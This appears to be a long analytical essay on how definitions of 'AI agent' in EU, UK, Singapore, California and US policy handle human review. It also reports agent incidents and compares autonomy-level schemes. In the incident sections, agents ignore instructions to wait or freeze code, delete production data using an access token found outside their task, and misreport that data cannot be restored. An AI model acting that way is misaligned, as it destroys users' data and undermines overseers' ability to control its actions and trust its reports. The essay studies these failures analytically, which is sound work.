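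The Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a rejected job application affects more directly than a lost booking. It leaves contracts and other laws to deal with most damage to business data.

The Act then requires providers to design high-risk systems for human review, so that people can oversee them, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the Act, the people overseeing these systems should also be aware of automation bias.

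There is a good argument for not exempting a system from the rules because it has a reviewer. An exemption would give every provider a reason to appoint one, and it would be hard to tell a careful reviewer from someone who clicks "approve" all day. Regulators can see that a review step exists, but usually can't see what share of errors it catches. The drawback is that a company with excellent reviewers gets no lighter classification than one with careless reviewers, so the public can't use the label "high-risk" to tell them apart.

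The Commission published the guidelines as a draft. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that they cover agentic systems among other things, that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026, and that the Commission was expected to adopt a final version afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

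The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, instead covered agentic AI and coding assistants as separate trends in its TechSonar report for 2025–2026. That would put many real examples of our two cases under different names, but it sorts them by the job they do, so a coding assistant that installs its own changes without review would still be called a coding assistant.

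### Where review does count: the UK and Singapore

At least one official definition of "AI agent" includes a lack of oversight. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government published in January 2025, describes an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that makes plans, carries out tasks in several steps and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Taken strictly, this definition clearly separates our two cases, because it excludes the reviewed coding agent.

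Hardly anyone reserves the word "agent" for systems with little oversight. Coding agents are the best-known agents, and most of their users would be surprised to hear that one stops being an agent when they read its output. It also isn't clear what counts as little oversight. A coding agent may work unsupervised for three hours and then submit a change for careful review, so whether it qualifies depends on whether you consider the three hours or the review.

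UK rules on automated decisions draw a clearer line, though they don't use the word "agent". Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, they are entitled to safeguards, including the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. So the law treats a loan refusal that goes straight to the customer differently from one that an employee has properly considered, even if the same software produced both.

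The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude reviewers who approve everything without reading it, so courts and regulators will have to decide how much attention is enough. The rule concerns decisions about people made using their personal data. Deleting a table of bookings is probably not such a decision, so the UK rule makes the right kind of distinction, but for a different set of cases.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closest to covering both parts of the problem. Its basic description of agents, as systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a goal, is as broad as the others and fits both of our cases. But it then tells organisations to assess each use by factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It recommends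 human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people may trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

An organisation that followed this advice would treat our two cases very differently, even if it used the same name for both. But the framework is voluntary, and someone who quotes only its description of agents will leave out the advice, which is the useful part.

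### California's attempt

In 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon proposed defining "agentic artificial intelligence" in law. His Senate Bill 1106 would also have required the state's emergency services office to consider such AI when analysing threats to critical infrastructure. Cabaldon argued that without distinctions between kinds of AI, the legislature could regulate some tools too much and others too little. *SB 1106* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, supported the aim but called his definition "neither simple nor broad".

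The June version of the bill covered only "stochastic" AI systems (those with an element of randomness) that could pursue goals in several steps, take actions such as running code or making purchases, and get out of their own network or command shell. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that otherwise backed the bill, objected to each part of this definition. For example, it pointed out that a system that could act and reach outside services would fall outside the definition just because it could not leave its network on its own.

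In our two cases, whether an agent meets the third condition depends on its permissions. A coding agent confined to a test environment would fall outside the definition, while an agent that could send commands to a cloud provider would fall inside it. But a reviewed coding agent often has internet access to download software, which might bring it inside the definition. An agent that wiped a database on the company's own network might never leave that network, and so might fall outside. The condition would therefore have sorted some pairs of agents correctly and others the wrong way round.

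The Center's proposed replacement began with "multiple coordinated AI agents", much like the OECD's description of agentic AI. As law, it would have been worse for our purposes because it would have excluded a single agent with the password to a live database, however little supervision that agent had.

In July the committee adopted a simpler text from Cabaldon. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces it. Agentic AI would mean a system that can pursue abstract or multistep goals by splitting them into tasks, can act in the world, and adjusts its behaviour based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". (The list of ways to act ends with "operating outside its own", and a noun seems to have gone missing.)

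The phrase about consent doesn't separate our cases. It applies to how the system adjusts its own behaviour, and a coding agent does this whenever a test fails and it tries another fix, even if a developer reads the finished change. The definition also depends on what a system "can" do. Many coding agents ask for approval by default but let users switch this off, so they can work without consent even in companies that always leave it on. An exclusion for systems that only answer direct prompts wouldn't separate the cases either, because it applies only if they also have neither network access nor a command shell, and coding agents usually have at least one of these.

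The bill would therefore have classified both cases as agentic AI. Separating agents from chatbots would have been an improvement, but Cabaldon's worry about regulating some tools too much and others too little would still have applied to tools within the new category.

SB 1106 did not get that far. The committee approved it 12 to 0 and it went to the Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 13 August lists it among 293 bills to be decided together, and according to GovBuddy the committee held it that day. Holding a bill in the last month of a two-year session normally ends it.

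The committee analysis also records that the Senate had passed SB 1106 by 39 votes to none. But the Senate voted in May, when the bill was apparently about something else, and FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) still lists the vote under the old title. Anyone who took the 39 votes as support for a definition of agentic AI would have been relying on a vote held before the bill's contents changed.

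### Should a definition mention review at all?

The privacy committee's analysis gives the fullest official argument for leaving such details out. Companies need to know whether a law applies to them without investigating how a system works inside. A definition should describe what a system does, because one tied to today's designs goes out of date. It is also easier for a legislature to narrow a broad term later, by defining a "covered AI system" for one law, than to widen a narrow term once other laws depend on it. California's definition of artificial intelligence, for example, took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes 18 months later.

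Another reason, which the analysis doesn't give, is that the customer arranges review, and the seller may not know about it. If a product counted as an agent only when nobody reviewed its work, the same product could be an agent in one office and not in the next, and it would become one when a manager switched off the approval step. A developer couldn't write accurate documentation for a product like that. Lawmakers also couldn't easily require review of agents, because a reviewed system would no longer be an agent and the requirement would no longer apply to it.

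That seems to me a strong case. The definition of a car doesn't mention whether the driver is sober, and drink-driving rules work well without it.

People use the word "agent" in many settings that the rules on using agents don't cover. Suppose a city wants an agent to answer residents' emails and issue refunds, and its tender asks for suppliers with experience of at least ten projects involving agentic AI, as defined by the state. A firm qualifies with 50 coding projects in which people checked the agents' work. The definition and the firm's answer are both accurate, but the city has learned very little about how the firm's agents behave when nobody checks them.

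Statistics about AI agents can also combine checked and unchecked uses. The OECD's blog post mentions survey data in which nearly half of the respondents on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, already used AI agents or planned to. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents had their work checked. Overall use can barely change while riskier use grows quickly. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 firms use agents this year, and 60 of them let an agent change live systems without review. If 620 of the firms use agents next year and 180 allow unreviewed changes, the share using agents rises from 60% to 62%, while the number exposed to the more dangerous use triples.

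SB 1106 would have produced official statistics of this kind, because its July text added agentic AI to the state's yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The inventory has to describe what each system can decide and what measures reduce its risks, so an official could record that an employee approves every action. A table that only counted the systems would leave out that detail.

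None of this shows that the broad definitions are wrong. The city could ask how many of the 50 projects ran without review, and the survey could include one more question. Both changes would be easy, but someone has to think of them, and an official definition probably makes people feel that such questions have already been considered.

A more serious weakness is that the argument for broad definitions assumes good rules on use exist elsewhere. Few AI-specific rules apply to the unreviewed agent in our second case. The EU's list of high-risk purposes mostly doesn't cover it, the UK's rule covers decisions about people, Singapore's framework is voluntary, and NIST was still asking questions. That leaves mainly contracts, general cybersecurity law and the company's own good sense.

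### "Super Intelligence"

A 2026 US executive order is a clear example of a label diverging from its legal scope. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on 29 September, told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI.

The executive order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, so both names apply to the same things. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless somebody changes them separately.

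In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A program that forecasts next week's demand for electricity meets the statutory definition, so a federal agency can now correctly call it Super Intelligence. Someone who knows only the usual meaning of the word would badly overestimate the program.

Federal agencies have used the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department web page that called an initiative the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about SI had "AI" in their names. Readers could reasonably think the two terms referred to different technologies.

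The day after Trump's order, California's governor signed an opposing order telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes this as "declaring the obvious". A federal office and a state office in Sacramento may now call the same software by different names.

The legal scope could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. Only Congress can put a definition into statute, and Giella quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, guaranteeing that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence.

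Companies that sell agents have kept the word "agent" as their products went from suggesting code to spending money. The federal government did the opposite when it changed the term "AI" but kept the same systems. In both cases the name is a poor guide to what changed. NIST has said that it is updating its communications to include the new term, so its "AI agents" may become "SI agents" with no change to their checkpoints.

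The order changed the name overnight without changing the software, but any effect on trust would be hard to attribute to the name alone. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so the choice of term now also signals political loyalty. If federal employees turned out to trust SI more than Californian officials trust AI, the difference might reflect attitudes to Trump rather than to the word. A grander name also doesn't necessarily raise trust, as experiments by Langer and colleagues showed for "artificial intelligence" itself.

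### The texts compared

The table shows where each text covers the features that matter for the two cases. "Definition" means that the feature helps determine what counts as an agent or, for the EU and UK, what the law applies to.

| Text | Autonomy | Tools | Outside effects | Human review | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's request | Definition | Definition | Limits the scope | Questions only | Questions only |
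| OECD, "AI agents" | Definition | Definition | Definition | – | – |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Definition | Through its agents | Definition | "Minimal" supervision | – |
| EU AI Act | Definition | For models only | Definition | Duty if high-risk | Duty if high-risk |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Definition | Implied | Definition | Little or none | – |
| UK rule on automated decisions | Definition | – | Effects on a person | Definition | Right to contest |
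| Singapore's framework | Definition | Definition | Definition | Guidance | Guidance |
| SB 1106, July text (not enacted) | Definition | Definition | Definition | Only for self-adjustment | – |

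## Have failures followed when agents were given work with fewer checks?

In 2025 and 2026, several people moved an agent from fairly safe work to live data, lost some of that data, and then publicly explained why they had trusted the agent. Their accounts are relevant to the least supported step in the argument about labels, that people don't correct for missing checkpoints. They may misremember their reasons or want to look sensible, so their accounts call for some caution.

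### A test inbox and a real one

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she used OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent from the student experiment described earlier, on a "toy inbox" of unimportant mail. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. It started deleting mail anyway. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows Yue telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

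Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software condenses the earlier part. By her account, the real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait was lost. She wasn't certain that this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, and thought she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails.

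Another engineer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake. She said it was a mistake. "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox", she wrote, in a reply quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*. She also said that OpenClaw had "gained" her trust. Among the cases, this is the clearest example of success in a safe setting raising trust in a riskier one.

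But Yue had asked for an approval step, and she mistakenly thought the agent would keep to it. The step existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing else prevented the agent from deleting mail. If the small inbox never triggered compaction, her weeks of success with it didn't show what compaction would do to that sentence, and more weeks would only have made her more confident.

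### An agent that had already gone wrong

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, began using Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He was trying "vibe coding", or describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. In a SaaStr post that month, he described building a rough prototype for fun in a few hours, with Replit doing some of the testing itself. He then started a second project that he hoped people would pay for.

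That project had a database of business contacts, with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the database anyway. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Lemkin restored it himself using Replit's rollback feature. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described this feature.

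In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin lists "blind trust in the AI" among his mistakes. He had let the agent manage the database and deployment without proper oversight, and had made no backups of his own. He seems to have carried his trust over from an easy prototype to a serious product.

But his posts at the time suggest that he kept relying on the agent after he had publicly stopped believing what it told him. Gizmodo reports that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app without being asked. On 17 July, the day before he reported the deletion, he wrote that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day", according to TechTarget. He had set himself 30 days to build the app, was spending at a rate of $8,000 a month, and found the work more addictive than any video game. Any of these could have kept him going without much trust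 in the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development and production databases. Lemkin's code freeze, like Yue's instruction to wait, had depended on the agent following it.

### A command that sounded reasonable

Alexey Grigorev teaches data engineering to large online classes and knew Terraform well before it destroyed his database. Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers to match a written plan. It keeps a "state file" that lists the servers it manages.

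In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes using Claude Code to set up a new website in February 2026. Claude advised him to keep the site separate from his course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file, Terraform's record of existing servers, on the old one, so Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why it was there, and stopped the agent.

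He then asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates and gave it access to an archive from his old computer. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the archive and put the old state file in place, so Terraform now managed the live course platform. The agent proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command removed the platform, its database and the automatic backups, which together held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

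Grigorev blames himself for delegating Terraform commands to the agent, which "removed the last safety layer". Of the people in these cases, he came closest to choosing to let an agent work unchecked, but he was watching and had caught one mistake about an hour earlier. The second time, he judged the agent's explanation instead of the list of planned deletions, which would have included the live database. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

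Cost directly explains part of this case. The shared setup saved at most $120 a year. If losing the course data would have cost him $50,000, the saving was worthwhile only if sharing raised the yearly chance of that loss by less than about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Access that nobody meant to give

The loss at PocketOS, described at the start, was less severe than it first looked. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the cloud provider Railway, Abdelwahab says Railway has since recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters. Even so, on that Saturday people arrived to collect rental cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings.

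The company's founder, Jer Crane, had not given the agent permission to delete anything. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage volumes. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway says narrower tokens existed, but admits that its process didn't make the right choice obvious.

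Crane says he considered the setup safe because "we were running the best model the industry sells" and his project had explicit safety rules. He also cites Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands. His trust therefore rested on the model's reputation and the product's marketing. He wrote this a day after the loss, after contacting lawyers, so he had a reason to stress how careful he had been.

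Crane also presents the agent's written "confession" as evidence of what went wrong. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Railway's logs of the command are better evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data.

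A dispute at Amazon involves the same question about access. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, fix a problem, and it deleted and recreated the system it was working on. This caused a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. One of the Financial Times's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

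Amazon replied that the problem came from a misconfigured role and could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro normally asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

Both sides could be right. The misconfigured role explains how the agent could delete the system, but not why nobody reviewed the deletion first. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so it evidently thought a second person could help. The engineers haven't explained themselves publicly, so we can't tell from this case whether they trusted Kiro because of earlier successes.

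### What carried the trust?

| Person | Stated grounds for trust | Safeguard the person expected to work | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | Weeks of success with the same product | Instruction to wait for approval | Size of the real inbox |
| Lemkin | "Blind trust" | Code freeze | Enthusiasm, a deadline, databases not separated |
| Grigorev | Thought the commands could be delegated | His own monitoring, automatic backups | Saving money, a missing state file |
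| Crane | The model's reputation, advertised guardrails | Staging environment, safety rules | A token with too much authority |
| AWS engineers | Not public | Kiro's request for authorization (by default) | A misconfigured role |

None of these people said they trusted a system because it was called an "AI agent". Yue's confidence came from the same product's success at the same kind of work. If its makers had called OpenClaw an "email sorter", she would have had the same weeks of success and probably the same confidence. Her case supports the claim that people carry trust from one setting to another, but it is little evidence that the label is the reason.

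The main error in these cases, as in the earlier PocketOS case, was misjudging which setting the agent was in. Yue and Lemkin, like Crane, thought a safeguard still protected them, and Grigorev thought he was deleting duplicates.

The label could still have had an effect. People may not notice how a word changes their expectations. Everyone named here was also a hands-on user, and Lee and See would expect such users to depend least on a general category. A manager who drops a review step because of what others say about agents is less likely than these users to write about it publicly.

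The one strong judgment about AI agents as a category came after a failure. Lemkin wrote in his retrospective, "You can't trust an AI Agent with anything", but he went on using Replit's agent heavily. Someone's general opinion of agents may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on one.

### Why people remove checks

The most common reason people give for using fewer checks is to save time. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that some programmers let Claude Code act without asking partly because it is faster. An anonymous Amazon engineer told her that people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That sounds more like complacency than a company decision.

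Nolan also reports that companies that have heard about dramatic gains at AI laboratories are pushing their own engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. Anthropic told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code. A large retailer or bank with old, poorly documented software may not get the same results. If Nolan is right about these companies' motives, they are relying on AI's record in a different kind of organisation. That is close to what the argument about labels predicts, although many of them may be buying the same products that the laboratories use, so their trust could come from the product rather than the label.

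Some people openly argue for fewer checks. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first when a live system breaks and call a person only when they can't fix the problem. Tane, who founded a company based on this idea, argues that agents can now do most of this work, which is a claim about their ability in the job itself. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, is worried because agents are extremely complex systems and would be controlling other systems. Tane expects that most teams won't adopt the idea.

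A company that drops review because it trusts its agents is likely to do so where they have done best, while a company short of reviewers will do so where the queue is longest, whatever the agents' record there. The software company described earlier, whose pull requests outgrew its reviewers, looks more like the second kind. A company's records of when it dropped each review step, and how the agent had been doing until then, could help tell the two apart.

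### Extensions that went well

Giving an agent more freedom often works. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. Without anyone approving each step, the agent agreed on a time with the cleaner by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection and then notified him.

Greenstein thought it reasonable to let an agent scan LinkedIn messages overnight, but wasn't sure he would let it answer customer feedback while he slept. Like the students who used OpenClaw, he trusted an agent more with some tasks than with others. This counts against the idea that one good experience with an "AI agent" leads people to trust every other use with that label.

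In a larger example, Lemkin says on SaaStr that he later released more than ten apps built with Replit and Claude Code, and that people have used them close to a million times. He also changed the setting, making the new apps simpler and keeping ten years of SaaStr's articles on an ordinary publishing system where the agent could not touch them.

People can use an app and still get wrong results, though. One of the apps estimates what a startup is worth, and for three weeks it was wrong by 37% for certain deals under $5 million, even though it had passed Lemkin's basic tests. During those weeks he would have counted every valuation as a successful use, including the wrong ones.

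### The missing count of uses

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures that become public

An incident list counts failures but not the total number of jobs, so it can't show how often agents fail. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells security software, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. If those were all the failures in a million jobs, the failure rate would be about one in 5,300. In a billion jobs, it would be about one in 5.3 million. If only one failure in a hundred became public, both rates would be a hundred times higher.

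News coverage also favours failures that do serious damage. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent on a production server had erased the finished season of a Swedish television competition. The backup had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The press is unlikely to cover an agent that deletes a folder with a good backup, or one that manages the same server for a year without trouble. The OECD's incident monitor will tend to miss such cases too, because it collects incidents from news sources, according to the AI Incident Database's page.

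Comparing checked with unchecked work requires the number of jobs of each kind as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a list has 40 incidents from unchecked jobs and 10 from checked ones. If there were 100,000 unchecked jobs and a million checked ones, the unchecked jobs caused incidents 40 times as often. If there were instead 20 million unchecked jobs, they caused incidents a fifth as often as the checked ones. Even knowing the number of jobs wouldn't isolate the effect of review, because the harder, riskier work may be concentrated in one group.

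A survey that counts firms with at least one agent failure doesn't show how often agents fail. A firm's chance of seeing a failure rises with the number of jobs it gives agents, just as an agent's chance of an error rises with the number of steps in a run. A firm that has run 700 jobs with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has about a 50% chance of at least one failure, and so does a firm that has run 70,000 jobs with a failure rate of one in 100,000. The result in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) could come from either failure rate, although one is a hundred times the other.

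Tests do provide a count of uses, so they can give a rate. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That rate applies to the situations the researchers chose, and agents may overstep more or less often on everyday requests. Overstepping also doesn't always cause damage, since it includes reading a file without permission as well as deleting a database.

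Cloud providers may be able to estimate how often agents delete things by mistake. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers can undo it. Railway could count how many deletions agents request and what share customers reverse. Unlike a list of incidents, this count would include the deletions that went well. It would miss mistakes that nobody noticed within 48 hours, and Railway would need a reliable way to tell an agent's request from a person's, because both can use the same kind of token.

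## Would narrower labels or levels of autonomy help?

If people can't tell from the words "AI agent" whether anyone checks the work, companies could use more informative labels. Researchers have proposed levels of autonomy, profiles with several ratings, and certificates. A scheme would solve the problem only if it distinguished a coding agent whose changes a developer reads from an agent that alters a live database with no one checking, and if that distinction led people to trust the two differently.

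Most of the schemes help at least a little to separate the two jobs, but there is hardly any evidence on whether people would respond to them. Researchers have tested levels of driving automation on drivers, and different approval steps on people using an AI agent. The levels, certificates and authorization records designed for AI agents are still mostly proposals.

### Five levels based on the user's role

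Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. To illustrate this, they imagine one agent, always with the same model and tools, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. Each level takes its name from the user's role:

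1. **Operator:** The user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes reports.
2. **Collaborator:** The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
3. **Consultant:** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. **Approver:** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
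5. **Observer:** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off, but can't redirect it.

Suppose a company uses one coding agent for both jobs. If the agent writes a change alone and a developer decides whether to accept it, the developer is an approver and the agent is at level 4. If the developer also comments on the plan, the agent is closer to level 3. If the agent alters the live database without approval, it looks like level 5.

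But level 5 is only for agents that users can't redirect. People who switch Claude Code to automatic approval can still interrupt it and give new instructions. If it also stops when it needs a password, it fits level 4, the same level as the reviewed agent. Level 4 agents are supposed to ask before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues admit that recognising those actions may be hard. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy won't ask before changing it.

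The levels also describe only the user's role during the work and leave out what happens to the result. The AI Agent Index, which used a similar scale, put Perplexity's Deep Research mode at level 5, but a bad research report does no harm until somebody acts on it. A level 4 agent that asks for a password and then deletes a table does harm immediately.

Any set of levels can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in every 100 actions, and all 10 take effect when nobody has to approve them. Adding a careless approver who stops one mistake moves the agent from level 5 to level 4, although the other 9 still take effect. Replacing that approver with a careful one who stops nine means only 1 takes effect, but the agent stays at level 4. Feng and colleagues similarly say that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as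 a level 5 agent.

### Rating what an agent can affect

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the most useful here because it depends on both how much an agent can change and the kind of environment it works in. An agent with intermediate powers is rated E.2 in a simulated environment, which people can often reset; E.3 in a mediated environment, where it affects the world only through people; and E.4 in a physical environment, where it acts on objects directly.

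Because a developer reviews every change, the coding agent's environment is mediated, which suggests E.3. The live database is harder to place because it is neither simulated nor physical, and no person mediates between it and the agent. E.4, the physical category, is a reasonable guess because changes to the database also persist and may be irreversible.

A single rating for a product would obscure this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a rating of E.3 because it acted mainly through people but could also change things directly through software. They warn that the same model's profile may "vary hugely" with its environment and tools, and see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

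The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, separates autonomy from authority. Autonomy is an agent's capacity to decide when and how to act, while authority is what it is permitted to do, from reading data to full administrative control. Bent's scheme gave a robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant the same autonomy rating. A World Economic Forum article about the classification (2025) distinguishes the two by authority. It says the assistant needs much more scrutiny because it can reach sensitive data and act for its user.

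Our two jobs might involve equal autonomy, but the agent with access to the live database has more authority. Authority doesn't show whether anyone is checking, though, because two agents may have the same database permissions while a person approves every command from only one of them. The World Economic Forum treats human oversight as a safeguard to choose after classifying the agent.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

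Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control. Language models make mistakes at every level of autonomy, but when a system takes many steps alone, one mistake can lead to others. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code might also override human control. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They reviewed products and research and judged how autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They did not compare accident rates.

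The general claim fits the earlier arithmetic, because removing a reviewer lets more mistakes through if nothing else changes, but other things often change. Feng and colleagues think full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's involvement would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, the agent is robustly aligned with human aims, and its capabilities are limited. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the agent's effects would stay contained.

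The levels that Mitchell and colleagues use depend on what a model controls inside a program. At the top, the model creates and runs new code. A coding agent that writes and runs its own tests could reach that level even if a developer reads every line before release. An agent that picks a ready-made deletion command from a list would be one level lower, so the scale could rank our two jobs the wrong way round. (They also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent confined to a test environment.)

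None of these researchers rated our two jobs, so the table applies their definitions.

| Scheme | Coding agent with review | Agent with unreviewed access to live data |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 3 or 4 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.3 | Roughly E.4 |
| World Economic Forum, authority | Lower | Higher |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Possibly the top level | Top level or one below |

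The level numbers may confuse buyers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes rival scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. "Level 4" on the scale by Feng and colleagues means a person still approves some actions, while in cars it means nobody has to be ready to take over.

### What the driving levels achieved

The model for several of these schemes is a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It has six levels:

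| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing while those conditions hold |
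| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The standard gave engineers and regulators a precise replacement for "self-driving". A person has to watch the road at level 2 but not at level 3, so the boundary between them marks where a human check is lost. All five systems in the survey about the name "Autopilot" are level 2, including Super Cruise, which is hands-free. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that regulators have typically used the levels to match their guidance to a vehicle's autonomy.

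Drivers have found the levels harder to use. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 experienced drivers in July 2018 for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. For each type of automation, respondents read its name and definition, then chose which of four tasks they would still perform: controlling speed, steering, monitoring their surroundings and responding in an emergency. On average, they classified 2.77 of the four tasks correctly, compared with the 2 expected from random guessing.

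Some respondents saw SAE's wording and others saw simpler definitions with new names. The researchers had tried three sets of names and used the best-scoring ones, but the new wording did better than SAE's for only two of the six levels. It did worse for two and made no clear difference for the other two. People understood the extremes best, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested replacing the six levels with two words, "driving" and "riding".

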